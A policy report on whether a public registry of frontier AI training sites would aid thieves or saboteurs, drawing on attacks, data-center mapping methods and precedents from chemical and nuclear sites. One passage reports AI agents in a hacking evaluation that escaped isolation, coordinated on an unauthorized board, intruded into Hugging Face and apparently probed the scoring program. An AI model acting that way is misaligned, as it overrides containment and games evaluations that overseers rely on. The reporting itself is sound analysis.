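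These users could send the model questions, but the report contains no evidence that they copied its weights, so Anthropic could still cut them off. The location they guessed was a web address, which would have been the same wherever the data center was.

Other companies may already be using Claude's public service to imitate it. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, though the claim comes from a competitor.

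### The intrusion into Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, disclosed that someone had broken into its systems. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own AI agents had probably done it between 11 and 13 July, during a test of their hacking abilities.

In an investigation published in August, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were apparently trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers.

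The agents attacked Hugging Face's online systems, so the location of its servers was irrelevant. They needed to escape their test environment and find weaknesses in the company's defences. A public list of which developers stored private models with Hugging Face could have interested a human thief, but nothing suggests that the agents used such a list.

This incident is worrying for frontier training sites because the agents came from inside a leading developer and the barriers meant to contain them failed, although no frontier weights were stolen from a training site. NIST's draft already counts autonomous agents as possible insiders. An agent working inside a training site might have access to the cluster's documentation, in which case it would not need a registry either.

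### Has anyone stolen frontier weights?

No theft of a leading closed model's weights had been publicly confirmed by December 2026. The closest known cases are leaks of weights that a developer had already given to others. In 2023, Meta shared its first Llama models with approved researchers, and within about a week someone posted the files online. Mistral, a French developer, said in 2024 that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a compressed version of an older model.

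Neither leak required anyone to enter a training site. The leaks show how quickly weights can spread once outside the developer's control, but they provide little evidence about how hard it would be to take weights from the developer's own servers.

The absence of confirmed thefts is only modest evidence that none has happened, because victims may not notice a theft or may have reasons to keep quiet about it. Suppose, for illustration, that each theft has a 10% chance of becoming public. The chance that five thefts would all stay secret is then about 59% (0.9⁵), and for 20 thefts it is about 12%. The lack of public cases therefore makes a large number of thefts less likely without ruling out a few. This calculation assumes that each theft becomes public or stays secret independently of the others, but a single skilled intelligence service might hide all of its operations equally well.

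### How the cases compare with the threat analyses

| Case | Target | What the attacker needed to know | Did a public record supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf strikes | Cloud sites | Coordinates | Unknown |
| Stargate UAE threat | AI site under construction | Coordinates | Unknown, but reportedly not public |
| Virginia plot | Cloud site | Address and routes | Unknown |
| Indianapolis shooting | Councillor's home | His home and his position | Yes, for his position |
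| Linwei Ding | Google's technical files | Where the files were | No |
| OpenAI messaging breach | Staff discussions | A way into the system | Unknown |
| Mythos Preview access | Restricted model | Contractor access and web address | Not a data center record |
| Hugging Face intrusion | Online systems | Technical weaknesses | No sign of it |

The thefts fit RAND's warning about insiders fairly well. Ding was an insider, and the people who used Mythos Preview reportedly got in through a contractor. None of the thefts is known to have depended on a building's address. However, none of these cases involved a thief who broke into a building or attached a device to a server's memory. Such attacks may be rare, or victims may not notice or disclose them.

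RAND did not try to predict sabotage, which caused the longest interruption in any of these cases, but its classes of attackers are still useful here. Iran, a state, can observe a site and strike it from a distance, while Pendley was an amateur who needed help to obtain a weapon. Withholding an address is more likely to hinder someone like Pendley, though even he had a list of addresses.

With so few cases, percentages would be misleading. Even if Iran, Pendley and a hypothetical third attacker whose sources we knew had all looked for data centers without using official records, the true share of such attackers who would use them could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. The actual evidence is weaker still, because we don't know what sources Iran or Pendley used.

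As far as is known, the places targeted had no official public registry of frontier training sites at the time. The cases show that some attackers can manage without one, but not how many others would have acted if a registry had made the search easier, or how many gave up because they couldn't find a site.

Physical attacks are also more likely than thefts to become public. A drone strike causes smoke and outages and is visible in satellite images, so the public nearly always hears about it. Ding's uploads went unnoticed for more than a year at one of the world's most technically capable companies. Counting known incidents would therefore overstate the share of attacks that involve a building's location and understate the share carried out by people who already had access to a company's systems.

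## What outsiders can learn about a site without a registry

Neither Iran nor Pendley explained how they found their targets, but researchers who map data centers publish their methods. These methods show roughly how much each registry entry would add to what an attacker could already find.

### How Epoch AI estimates a site's capacity

The search usually starts with a tip. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the institute follows company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases. After reading that Amazon had data centers in a Mississippi county, its researchers searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land. They recognised the buildings by their resemblance to Amazon's site in Indiana. They have also come across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for one of Meta's.

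A data center can look like a warehouse or factory in images taken from above, so researchers look for a combination of cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators, and a nearby substation. If they can't find a site in the images, they use AI tools to search for documents that mention it, and a permit often gives the address.

Permits also help outsiders estimate a site's size. Backup generators burn diesel, so an American operator normally needs an air quality permit, and the file lists the number and power of the generators. Operators often install enough to run the whole site, although this is less common at the largest AI sites. Some applications include blueprints, the planned number of buildings and the owner's name. Companies also volunteer details. Crusoe, which built the Abilene site, published information about the site's power capacity and number of chips in a 2024 report.

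If nobody has published the capacity, the researchers estimate it from the cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. They compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that a unit's capacity depends closely on features such as the number and size of its fans. They then count the units in a satellite image and calculate:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

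Researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two large fans, at a Google building in Nebraska. Their model estimated a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, close to the figure of about 212 megawatts that corresponds to the water flow in a permit.

A second formula converts power into a number of chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for other hardware)

For many types of server, Epoch AI assumes that total IT power is 1.74 times what the chips themselves draw. At that ratio, a building with 100 megawatts of IT power would hold about 57,000 chips that draw 1,000 watts each, or about 41,000 that draw 1,400 watts. Epoch AI often has to infer the type of chip from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened, and a wrong guess makes the chip count wrong.

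#### How accurate the estimates are

Epoch AI considers its power estimates accurate to within a factor of 1.4, so a site listed at 1,000 megawatts probably has between about 710 and 1,400. Where the researchers could compare the cooling model's estimate with another figure, the estimate was between 77% and 118% of that figure. However, they had adjusted the model using some of the same data, so it may be less accurate at new sites.

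Unfamiliar equipment can cause much larger errors. The researchers first mistook the condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. They guard against such mistakes by comparing sources. For each building at Abilene, they had six estimates of total power, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and chose 147.

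The published costs contain less independent information than they seem to, because Epoch AI assumes $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, whatever chips a site uses. At that rate, New Carlisle's 1,037 megawatts would cost $39.4 billion, nearly the same as Epoch AI's published figure of $39.3 billion. A competitor would learn much more from an operator's actual accounts.

#### What the database misses

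Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. In late November, the database listed 96 sites with a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts. Epoch AI concentrates on large sites, mainly in the United States, and leaves out most that opened before 2024, so a site missing from the database is not necessarily secret.

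Outsiders would struggle to fill some gaps even with more staff. Many governments don't put permits online, and sites below 100 megawatts attract less news coverage. Amazon's standard building has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Even when Epoch AI has measured a site well, it may not know who rents the chips, because rental agreements are often secret.

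### Checking companies' claims from above

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with announcements by its builder, Khazna. In April 2025, Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month showed that workers had not finished the foundations, and the steelwork appeared to be nearing completion only in August. Khazna might have meant something narrower by "steel structures", but a registry that copied companies' statements without checking them could easily be wrong about construction progress.

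The Federation also describes a 2025 flight over Colossus in Memphis that revealed 35 gas turbines, when xAI had permission for 15. After residents complained, the company began removing the extra ones. Local people learned about the turbines without an official list of data centers, although someone had to pay for the flight.

In late 2024, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images reveal little about the number and type of chips in a data center or the power they use. The Federation is more optimistic about rough estimates of capacity but agrees that a satellite can't see chips indoors. It also doubts that analysts can reliably find even a very large data center without some idea of where to look. A recent, detailed image can cost hundreds to several thousand dollars, and interpreting it takes training.

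Someone who uses Epoch AI's results needs neither the money nor the training. Many official records are also free. UnGovr's *Data Center Data Sources* lists the material behind another public tracker, including environmental registers, generator inventories, planning files and county records of land ownership. A national registry would therefore repeat much of what governments already publish, but readers would no longer have to search the records of dozens of offices.

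### Data centers outside the United States

Public information is much patchier outside the United States. For *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) compiled a dataset of 775 non-US data center projects in 123 countries to find out which governments could regulate the projects through their operators.

The researchers asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, the same question about each of 193 countries. When Perplexity found nothing clear, they searched Google and industry databases. They recorded 26 variables for each project, with links to the sources, and used a script to extract more information from those pages. People reviewed everything before it entered the dataset. The researchers stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, before work began on many of today's largest sites.

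The projects account for $360 billion of existing and planned investment. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of the total by investment. The researchers could not identify an operator for 53% of the projects, which represent 36% of the investment. One reason may be that planned projects don't always have an announced operator. Chip counts were not public for most projects either, so the researchers used investment as a rough substitute for compute.

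Richardson and colleagues call the dataset a sample and warn that some countries deliberately underreport their computing projects, with particular gaps in China. Each of the 775 entries can cover several facilities or a national cloud service. Most entries are far smaller than a frontier training site. Epoch AI's cost estimate for New Carlisle alone equals about 11% of the dataset's recorded investment.

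A registry would add much more information in these countries than in Texas or Indiana. Regulators would gain the most from operators' names, since they can't request a company's records without knowing which company to ask. An attacker could use the names too, but would find a security plan much more useful.

### Could a developer hide a large site?

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) concluded in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites can reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, if nobody is deliberately hiding them. New Carlisle has about 100 times that capacity.

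A 10-megawatt site stands out because its hardware fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling equipment normally found on much larger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. The cooling equipment at a one-megawatt site looks like that of a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 H100s fits in a shipping container and has no distinctive exterior.

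The 10-megawatt threshold rests on one open analysis, in which a classifier found every site above that size and missed all four smaller ones. Four sites are too few to show exactly where detection fails. The Federation's doubts about searching without a lead also suggest that finding sites across a whole country may be harder than the classifier's perfect score on larger sites implies.

Deliberate concealment makes detection harder still. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they expect sites near the top of that range to be difficult to hide. They also tried to use sales records to set an upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to their owners, and Koopmanschap and Barten judged that much of the remainder was probably traceable, leaving about a million unaccounted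 for. The largest hidden cluster is probably much smaller than that, since the missing chips are unlikely to all be in one place.

#### Under the sea

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could train a frontier model on the seabed. It assumes a cluster equivalent to 100,000 H100s, which would need 150 to 200 megawatts. Power cables of that capacity are routine, and cold water makes cooling easier.

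Maintenance is the main problem with putting a data center on the seabed. Technicians in an ordinary data center constantly reconnect cables and replace failed parts, but they can't open a sealed capsule underwater. Servers in Microsoft's experimental capsule off Orkney failed at about an eighth of the rate on land. But the capsule held only 864 servers and none of the AI chips that frontier training needs, and its dry nitrogen atmosphere would not prevent failures in the optical links between chips. A state would have to install a lot of spare equipment and accept long delays.

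Construction would also be easy to notice. Only about 60 cable-laying ships exist worldwide, perhaps 20 to 30 of them suitable for power cables, and commercial ships carry tracking transponders. Once the site was running, a satellite could probably detect its heat only in calm, shallow water. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state with something to hide would more likely build underground or disguise the site as another industrial building. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that inspectors would struggle to find a well-hidden site whose staff kept it secret.

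These studies concern governments that break treaties and would spend heavily on concealment. A commercial developer must apply for permits, hire thousands of workers and arrange a grid connection, usually as quickly as possible.

#### A temporary secret

Applied Digital, a former cryptocurrency mining company, began building a 430-megawatt data center in the southern United States without saying where. According to Tom's Hardware's *New AI data center buildout being done in secret location*, the company's chief executive, Wes Cummins, said the small town nearby was not ready for national attention. He planned to name the site by February 2026 and expected the public to "find out everything about it".

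His expectation fits the research, since a site that size is more than 40 times Koopmanschap and Barten's threshold. The secrecy was meant to last only through early construction, when there were no model weights to steal and little equipment to destroy. It might have delayed local opposition, but it could do little to protect the finished site.

### The 2018 leak of Amazon's addresses

In October 2018, WikiLeaks published what it said was a confidential Amazon document from late 2015. The 20-page document listed more than 100 data centers in nine countries. According to DatacenterDynamics, Amazon had mostly kept these locations secret or obscured them by using other company names. Amazon declined to comment on the leak, and Data Center Knowledge said the list's accuracy was unclear.

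TechSpot's *Wikileaks dumps Amazon data center locations for all to see* reported that, besides addresses, the document included contact names, phone numbers and email addresses for many sites, and notes about access, such as which facilities required special approval.

The leak resembles a natural experiment in publishing a registry, because it made the addresses of a large company's sites public all at once and without the company's consent. No later attack is publicly known to have relied on the list. The list could not have given Iran the addresses of the sites Iran attacked in 2026, because none of the nine countries it covers is in the Gulf. Pendley could more plausibly have used it, because it included 38 buildings in northern Virginia, where he planned his attack, but the Justice Department did not say where he got his addresses.

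Even if Pendley never saw the leaked document, one case would be weak evidence about the leak's effect. If the listed buildings would normally be the target of one plot every 20 years on average, a leak that doubled that rate would raise the chance of exactly one plot in the eight years since only from about 27% to 36%. There was also no comparable company whose addresses stayed secret, and Amazon may have improved its security after the leak.

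A better-supported lesson is that such lists go out of date. Bloomberg's *Amazon Data Center Tally Tops 900 Amid AI Frenzy, Documents Show* (2025) reported that Amazon had more than 900 facilities in over 50 countries. Even if Amazon still used every building on the 2015 list, the list would cover only about an eighth of its facilities. Bloomberg also described the network as much larger than commonly understood, partly because Amazon rents space in hundreds of other companies' buildings. This rented space provided about a fifth of Amazon's computing power. Outsiders had evidently overlooked many of these sites, although they are unlikely places to train a frontier model.

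### Which details are visible

The table shows what outsiders can usually learn about a very large site and what an accurate public entry would add. The last column is a judgement based on the research above.

| Detail | What outsiders usually know | What a public entry would add |
|---|---|---|
| **Usually visible** | | |
| Location | Found through news, permits and images | Little |
| Buildings, power and cooling | Visible in satellite images | Little |
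| **Can be estimated** | | |
| Capacity | Usually within a factor of 1.4 | An exact figure |
| Type and number of chips | Inferred from the owner and the power | Confirmation, or a large correction |
| **Normally hidden** | | |
| Tenants | Sometimes announced, often secret | A good deal |
| Interior layout | Fragments | The location of storage and other sensitive rooms |
| Guards, alarms and networks | Almost nothing | Nearly everything |

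Some details are easier to see during construction than afterward. Before the roof goes on, a satellite can photograph a data hall's foundations, and the Federation explains that an analyst may be able to use the images to estimate how many rows of equipment the hall will hold. Those images remain available after the building is finished. Epoch AI used published blueprints, photographs and satellite images to measure the land at Colossus 1, Abilene and Meta's planned Hyperion site. An operator who wants to keep a layout secret has to consider this before filing the first planning application.

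A single press release can make a tenant's name public. Anthropic's use of New Carlisle and Colossus 1 is already known, so withholding its name from those entries would achieve little. At other sites, the tenant's name may be the only fact an attacker can't get from permits and photographs. A registry could therefore name only the tenants that companies have already announced.

### What a state can find out

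A government has many ways to learn about a site besides buying satellite pictures. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) discusses infrared images, customs records for key components, and electricity data that a state could obtain through espionage. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds geophysical methods that armed forces and intelligence agencies already use to detect underground construction. It also suggests that a working data center may stand out in infrared because its temperature changes little during the day.

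These methods are better for finding a data center than for learning what it is used for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that satellite images are unlikely to distinguish an AI data center from any other kind. To learn which developer uses the site, a state may have to intercept communications or recruit an insider, so a public list of tenants could save even a capable intelligence service some effort.

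A lone attacker cannot use any of these methods, but he can find the largest American sites on Epoch AI's website. A registry would be more useful to him for finding small or foreign sites and rented rooms in ordinary buildings. A foreign intelligence service might already have found these.

A public registry's size threshold would therefore matter considerably. In the United States, a list of sites above 100 megawatts would probably reveal few that aren't already publicly known, but one starting at one megawatt would reveal many that look like ordinary commercial buildings from outside. Few of these smaller sites could train a frontier model, but some might hold a copy of a finished one, which would be as valuable to a thief as one taken from the site that trained it.

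## How withholding worked for other hazardous or critical sites

Governments had to decide what to publish about dams, chemical plants and nuclear reactors long before anyone proposed a registry of training sites. Some of the American decisions are more than 20 years old, so there is some evidence of how they turned out.

### RAND's study of federal maps and databases

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US agencies removed maps, images and technical documents from their websites, often in a hurry. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies maps and satellite analysis to the US armed forces, asked RAND whether such material would help terrorists. RAND's *Mapping the Risks* (2004) defines geospatial information broadly enough to include a satellite image and a report that gives a factory's address.

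Some of the researchers devised attacks on different kinds of target and estimated the damage, to work out what information attackers would need. Others searched more than 5,000 federal web pages, found 465 programs and offices that published geospatial information, and picked out 629 of their datasets that looked likely to contain details about important sites. The two groups then rated how useful each dataset would be to an attacker and how easily he could learn the same facts elsewhere, for example from a trade journal or a visit to the site.

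| Rating | Datasets | Share of the 629 |
|---|---|---|
| Seemed relevant at first glance | 493 | 78.4% |
| Potentially useful to an attacker | 36 | 5.7% |
| Useful and hard to find elsewhere | 4 | 0.6% |
| Essential to an attack | 0 | 0% |

The first row shows the data specialists' impression before they consulted colleagues who had studied attacks. The large drop from the first row to the second suggests that officials who know their records well but have never thought through an attack may withhold too much.

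The researchers chose suspicious-looking datasets, so the share of sensitive material in all federal data was probably below 0.6%. Their ratings are expert judgements that have not been tested by a real attack. They also couldn't open two of the four datasets in the third row because agencies had already password-protected them.

RAND found plenty of public information for choosing a target but very little for planning an attack. Phone books and road maps give the location of most important sites, and a scuba diver's website even described the currents around an oil platform off California. But RAND found only a few sources for the detailed layout of a nuclear plant. It considered locations harmless, with an important exception for hidden weak points, such as a junction on which a whole power grid depends. A registry that listed the substation and cable route for every training site could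 reveal such a weak point, because readers could look for a substation or route that several sites share.

Agencies had withdrawn 39 of the datasets that RAND identified. These included all four in the third row, but none of the other 35 scored above "low" for significance. By RAND's ratings, about nine in ten withdrawals did little for security. *Government Web Secrecy Doesn't Provide Security* (Moulton, 2004), written for the transparency group OMB Watch, concluded that the removals had been "unnecessary and unproductive". That goes further than RAND, which thought the withdrawals might have been prudent just after the attacks and did not rule out that some federal data would help an attacker.

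RAND also doubted that secrecy could achieve much by itself, because terrorists who can't learn enough about one dam can attack another, or use a bigger bomb that needs less precise placement. This argument is weaker for the theft of AI models, because a thief who wants the most capable model may have only a handful of sites to choose from, so he can't easily switch to one that is better documented.

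RAND's study did not examine what an attacker could learn by combining sources, which is a serious gap for anyone designing a registry. It found that about 40% of the 70 datasets with low or medium significance were tools for comparing sites, such as a searchable website about energy facilities. RAND thought these tools might help an attacker pick a better target, though it found no compelling evidence that attackers look for the best one. A national registry that readers could sort by capacity would be the same type of tool.

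In its 2004 press release *Publicly Available Federal Geospatial Information of Little Unique Use to Terrorists*, RAND summarized its study's method as three questions for officials to ask: whether the information is useful to attackers, whether attackers could get it elsewhere, and whether withholding it would harm legitimate users more than it would improve security. The researchers could answer the first two for hundreds of datasets. To answer the third, they looked for research measuring the benefits of public access but found very little.

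### Accident scenarios at chemical plants

American companies that handle large amounts of dangerous chemicals must send the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a risk management plan. It includes an "off-site consequence analysis", which estimates how an accidental release could affect the surrounding area. The *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999) limited public access to these analyses. President Clinton signed it less than seven weeks after the deadline for the first plans, which EPA's fact sheet on the law (1999) gives as 21 June 1999.

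The law required the government to assess the benefits and risks of public access before writing detailed rules. Officials concluded that public access would encourage companies to prevent accidents, but that an online database of the scenarios would increase the risk of a deliberate release. According to EPA's fact sheet on the final rule (2000), one successful terrorist attack on a chemical plant could do more harm than many accidents.

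Residents could no longer search the worst-case scenarios online, download them or read them anonymously. They could still read paper copies in at least 50 federal reading rooms if they showed photo identification and signed in. Each month, visitors could see the scenarios for up to ten plants anywhere in the country, plus those for any plant that might affect the area where they lived or worked. They could take handwritten notes but not photocopies. The rest of each plan stayed online, including the plant's accident history and its steps to prevent accidents.

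EPA also set up a service that told people whether an address might lie within the danger zone of any plant. The answer did not name the plant, but it explained how to identify it. Officials had good reason to offer this service, because their assessment had found that the public responds much more to information that someone has already interpreted. A resident asking whether a gas cloud could reach the local school may find a plain answer more useful than a table of chemical quantities.

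Very few people now use the reading rooms. EPA's 2025 filing, *Distribution of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information*, reports 36 visits from 2022 to 2024. None of the state and local agencies EPA contacted for an earlier filing had recorded any visits. EPA estimates that the address service receives about 322 queries a year.

Residents may not want the information, or the appointment and identity check may put them off. EPA expects visits to fall further, partly because people increasingly use a website called Right to Know. Whatever the reason, a government that moves information from the internet to a reading room should expect almost nobody to read it there. The figures don't show whether the restrictions prevented any attacks, because no comparable group of plants kept its scenarios online.

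The limit of ten plants a month would also work less well for AI. Thousands of chemical plants file plans, so the limit makes copying the national collection very slow. Epoch AI's database of large data centers had only 96 entries in late November. Under the same limit, one visitor could read about the ten largest sites on the first day and copy a register of that length in ten months.

### Nuclear plants

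The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, releases a plant's location and general design but withholds detailed layout drawings, current weaknesses and security matters, according to its *Withholding Criteria*. The most sensitive documents, which describe the guards and other defences, receive protection similar to that of classified files.

The NRC drew this line after a long internal argument. In 2002 it decided to withhold information that would give a terrorist a "clear and significant benefit". Two years later, the commissioners lowered the threshold to information that "could reasonably be expected to be useful" in an attack. The new threshold could cover almost any fact about a reactor, so staff needed a way to limit it.

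Reyes (2004), in *Withholding Sensitive Unclassified Information Concerning Nuclear Power Reactors from Public Disclosure*, proposed five factors for them to consider:

- the kinds of attack in which the information might help
- the harm that such an attack could do to the public
- how far the plant's security depends on the information
- whether an attacker could find it elsewhere
- whether everyone else who holds it will also protect it

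*Staff Requirements* (Vietti-Cook, 2004) recorded the commissioners' approval of the approach in November 2004, and the NRC's *Withholding of Sensitive Information for Nuclear Power Reactors* still described it in 2023.

Reyes, the agency's executive director for operations, warned against expecting too much from secrecy. He wrote that when a fact is already public, it may be better to change the plant's security than to withhold the fact. This is close to Kerckhoffs's advice to army cipher designers. Reyes also feared that strict controls on engineering documents could make a reactor less safe, because the people who run it might share less with one another.

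Protecting security information also made it harder for the public to judge how well nuclear plants were defended. In September 2004, the NRC announced that it would keep inspecting the plants' physical security but stop publishing the results, though state officials and the police would still receive relevant information (NRC 2004). The reasoning for withholding those results would also apply to a public list of security grades for training sites.

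Officials can also apply such rules too broadly. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Senseless Deprivation* accuses the NRC of withholding hundreds of documents about fire protection that the plants' owners had not asked it to keep secret. The Union is an advocacy group and a frequent critic of the agency, but it supports secrecy for information that would help saboteurs. It argues that residents had a legal right to the fire documents and got a distorted picture of the plants' safety without them. A data center registry could have the same problem if officials withheld information about a site's diesel tanks or fire record just because it was filed with the guard schedule.

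### Two breaches of government registers

Confidential reporting works only if the government can keep the information secret. McKernon and colleagues cite the US database of organisations that handle dangerous pathogens as a precedent. These organisations have to disclose who has access to the material and how they protect it. Intruders have broken into at least two other federal systems that held similarly sensitive information.

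#### The Office of Personnel Management

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages the federal workforce, discovered two related breaches in 2015. One affected the personnel records of 4.2 million people. The other affected 21.5 million people whose details were in background checks on current, former and prospective employees and contractors. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that 3.6 million people were in both groups, which makes 22.1 million in total.

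OPM (2015) concluded "with high confidence" that the intruders had stolen the background files, including Social Security numbers and about 5.6 million people's fingerprints. Federal News Network's *21.5 million people impacted by breach of OPM’s background investigation databases* adds that they took the usernames and passwords applicants had used to fill in their forms. The intruders had access from May 2014 to April 2015, though officials said they were active for only about seven months.

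If someone stole a register that held access codes and floor plans, operators could change the codes, as people change stolen passwords, but the floor plans, like stolen fingerprints, would remain useful to the thief. The OPM files also show why a register should not name the people who can reach the weights. Background checks cover matters such as a person's finances, and a foreign intelligence service could use them to decide whom to bribe or threaten.

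#### The chemical security system

The second breach is a closer parallel, because the system held security plans for hazardous sites. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran the system for a program that protected chemical plants against terrorists. According to CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification*, an intruder entered a remote-access device made by the company Ivanti between 23 and 26 January 2024. The intruder installed a webshell, a hidden program for sending commands to the machine, and used it several times over two days.

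The system's surveys gave each plant's name and address, the amounts of dangerous chemicals it held and how it stored them. The vulnerability assessments described each site's weaknesses and where its security features were. The security plans covered fences, locks, alarms and computer defences, and how the company had dealt with each weakness. Companies had also submitted names, dates of birth and sometimes passport numbers so that the government could check staff and visitors for links to terrorism.

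CISA warned that the intruder might have reached all of this, but it found no evidence that they copied any of it or got beyond the Ivanti device. The records were encrypted, and the intruder's type of access did not expose the keys.

| | OPM, 2015 | Chemical security system, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Established | Theft of background and personnel files, fingerprints and passwords | Entry to one device and repeated use of a webshell |
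| Feared, but not established | Not applicable to the stolen files | Access to surveys, vulnerability assessments, security plans and staff details |
| No evidence found | Effects on health, payroll or retirement records | Copying of data, theft of passwords or movement beyond the device |

The 2024 case is therefore evidence that a government's cybersecurity agency can fail to keep intruders out, and that encryption with well-protected keys may limit the damage when they get in. It would be wrong to cite it as a theft of chemical plants' security plans.

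The plants' owners learned about the danger slowly. The Record first reported the incident in March, according to its article *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities*. CISA (2024) sent its formal letter to the companies on 20 June, almost five months after the intrusion. If the plans had leaked, an attacker would have had all that time to use them before some owners knew to move a camera or change a patrol. A law that creates a register of training sites could require the government to warn operators within days of a suspected breach, even before investigators know what happened.

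Collecting less data also had a drawback. CISA had no authority to collect contact details for the people it checked, so it couldn't warn them directly and had to ask their employers to do it. But CISA could have stored less of its other data without causing this problem. Congress let the program's legal authority expire in July 2023, and half a year later CISA was still storing plans it could no longer enforce.

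The two breaches show that a leak can range from a brief intrusion to a year of access, and that what the government stores and how it stores it matter at least as much as who has permission to read it. They can't be used to estimate how often registers leak, because the public rarely hears about the systems that intruders fail to enter.

### How far the comparisons hold

A training site differs from a chemical plant mainly in that a thief can copy what it holds over the internet. The chemical plant rules and the NRC's guidance mainly address people who want to cause a release of dangerous material, and RAND's study also focused on physical attacks. These sources are useful evidence about withholding addresses and floor plans, which matter for sabotage, but much less useful for tenants' names or network diagrams, which could help a thief who never comes near the building.

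The dangers also fall on different people. A gas leak or reactor accident can kill people who live nearby, so they have a strong claim to know what is on the site. A data center's fuel and batteries can burn and its turbines pollute the air, but the model weights don't endanger the neighbours. If someone steals the weights and uses them for cyberattacks, the victims may be on another continent. Residents therefore need to know about a training site's emissions and fire risks but have less need to know which model it is training.

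Officials can't copy the NRC's rules unchanged. Under Reyes's framework, information is sensitive only if it relates to a release or diversion of radioactive material that could harm the public. A similar test for data centers that considered only harm to people nearby would allow the government to publish which hall holds the checkpoints. The rules would have to count theft of the checkpoints as a harm in itself.

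Training sites also change faster than reactors. A plan of a nuclear plant may stay accurate for decades, while the owner of a training site may add buildings every few months and replace the chips within a few years. Some leaked details would therefore soon be useless to an attacker. But a regulator would have to update the register just as often to keep it accurate, and an intruder with lasting access could read each update.

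Regulation distinguishes frontier training sites from nuclear reactors more than private ownership does, since companies also own many American reactors and most of the country's chemical plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors, sets their security requirements and inspects plants for compliance. It can publish a plant's location knowing that armed guards protect it. No authority has comparable powers over frontier training sites.

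Reyes anticipated this problem when he considered other types of site. Reactors have extensive security programs, so much of the engineering information about them could remain public. At sites with weaker security, he wrote, the engineering itself may be the main defence, and protecting information about it may matter more. Many training sites probably have weaker security too, at least for now, which is a reason to protect their floor plans more strictly than the NRC protects general information about a reactor's design. It is a weaker reason to hide their addresses, because anyone can already find most of the large sites.

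## Reporting laws and the public cost of secrecy

Neither the United States nor the European Union had a public registry of frontier training sites in December 2026. Two bodies of law determine what companies must report. AI safety laws concern developers and their models and cover some of the most dangerous details, such as how a company protects its weights. Officials generally keep these details confidential. Energy and environmental laws concern buildings and cover facts such as electricity and water use. Many of these laws also keep each site's figures from the public, although these would be much less useful to a thief or saboteur.

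### The federal duty to report locations

The United States came closest to a national register under President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required companies to report the location and computing power of large clusters to the Commerce Department. The order also directed the department to propose a rule requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models (Federal Register, 2023). That rule would have given officials the names of some tenants.

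Until the department chose its own threshold, the reporting duty applied to clusters in a single data center that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ a second at the 16-bit precision common in training, so the threshold equaled about 100,000 H100s. New Carlisle has roughly eight times that capacity. Officials could have found the addresses of such large sites without the reports, but not their exact computing power.

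The Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-control agency, proposed a more detailed version in the Federal Register (2024). Every quarter, a company would have had to notify the bureau if it planned to acquire a cluster above the threshold within six months, or to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The company would then have had 30 days to answer the bureau's questions. The proposal dropped the condition that all the machines be in one data center, so it could have covered a cluster spread across several linked sites.

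The list of topics for these questions left out location, although the bureau could have included it and elsewhere in the document restated the order's requirement to report it. The list did include the physical and cyber defences around the weights and the training process, which would interest a thief more than an address.

The bureau called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to collect and store it. The Defense Production Act, the law behind the proposal, would have prohibited publication unless the President found that secrecy was contrary to the national defence. The bureau estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, but these probably included most of the companies whose models are worth stealing. Companies would have sent their first notice to a departmental email address, which seems careless for such a register, though the bureau planned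 to set a separate procedure for the detailed answers.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, as the law firm Jenner & Block notes in *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The proposal never became a final rule, and AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in an archive of AI laws, still lists it as proposed. But the bureau had already sent developers a mandatory survey in January 2024, so federal files may still contain some of their answers.

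### Proposals in Congress

As of May 2026, no federal law required private data centers to report their energy or water use, according to Compute Law Blog's *Energy and water use reporting for AI data centers*. Members of Congress have introduced several bills that would require this. Any not passed by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, will lapse.

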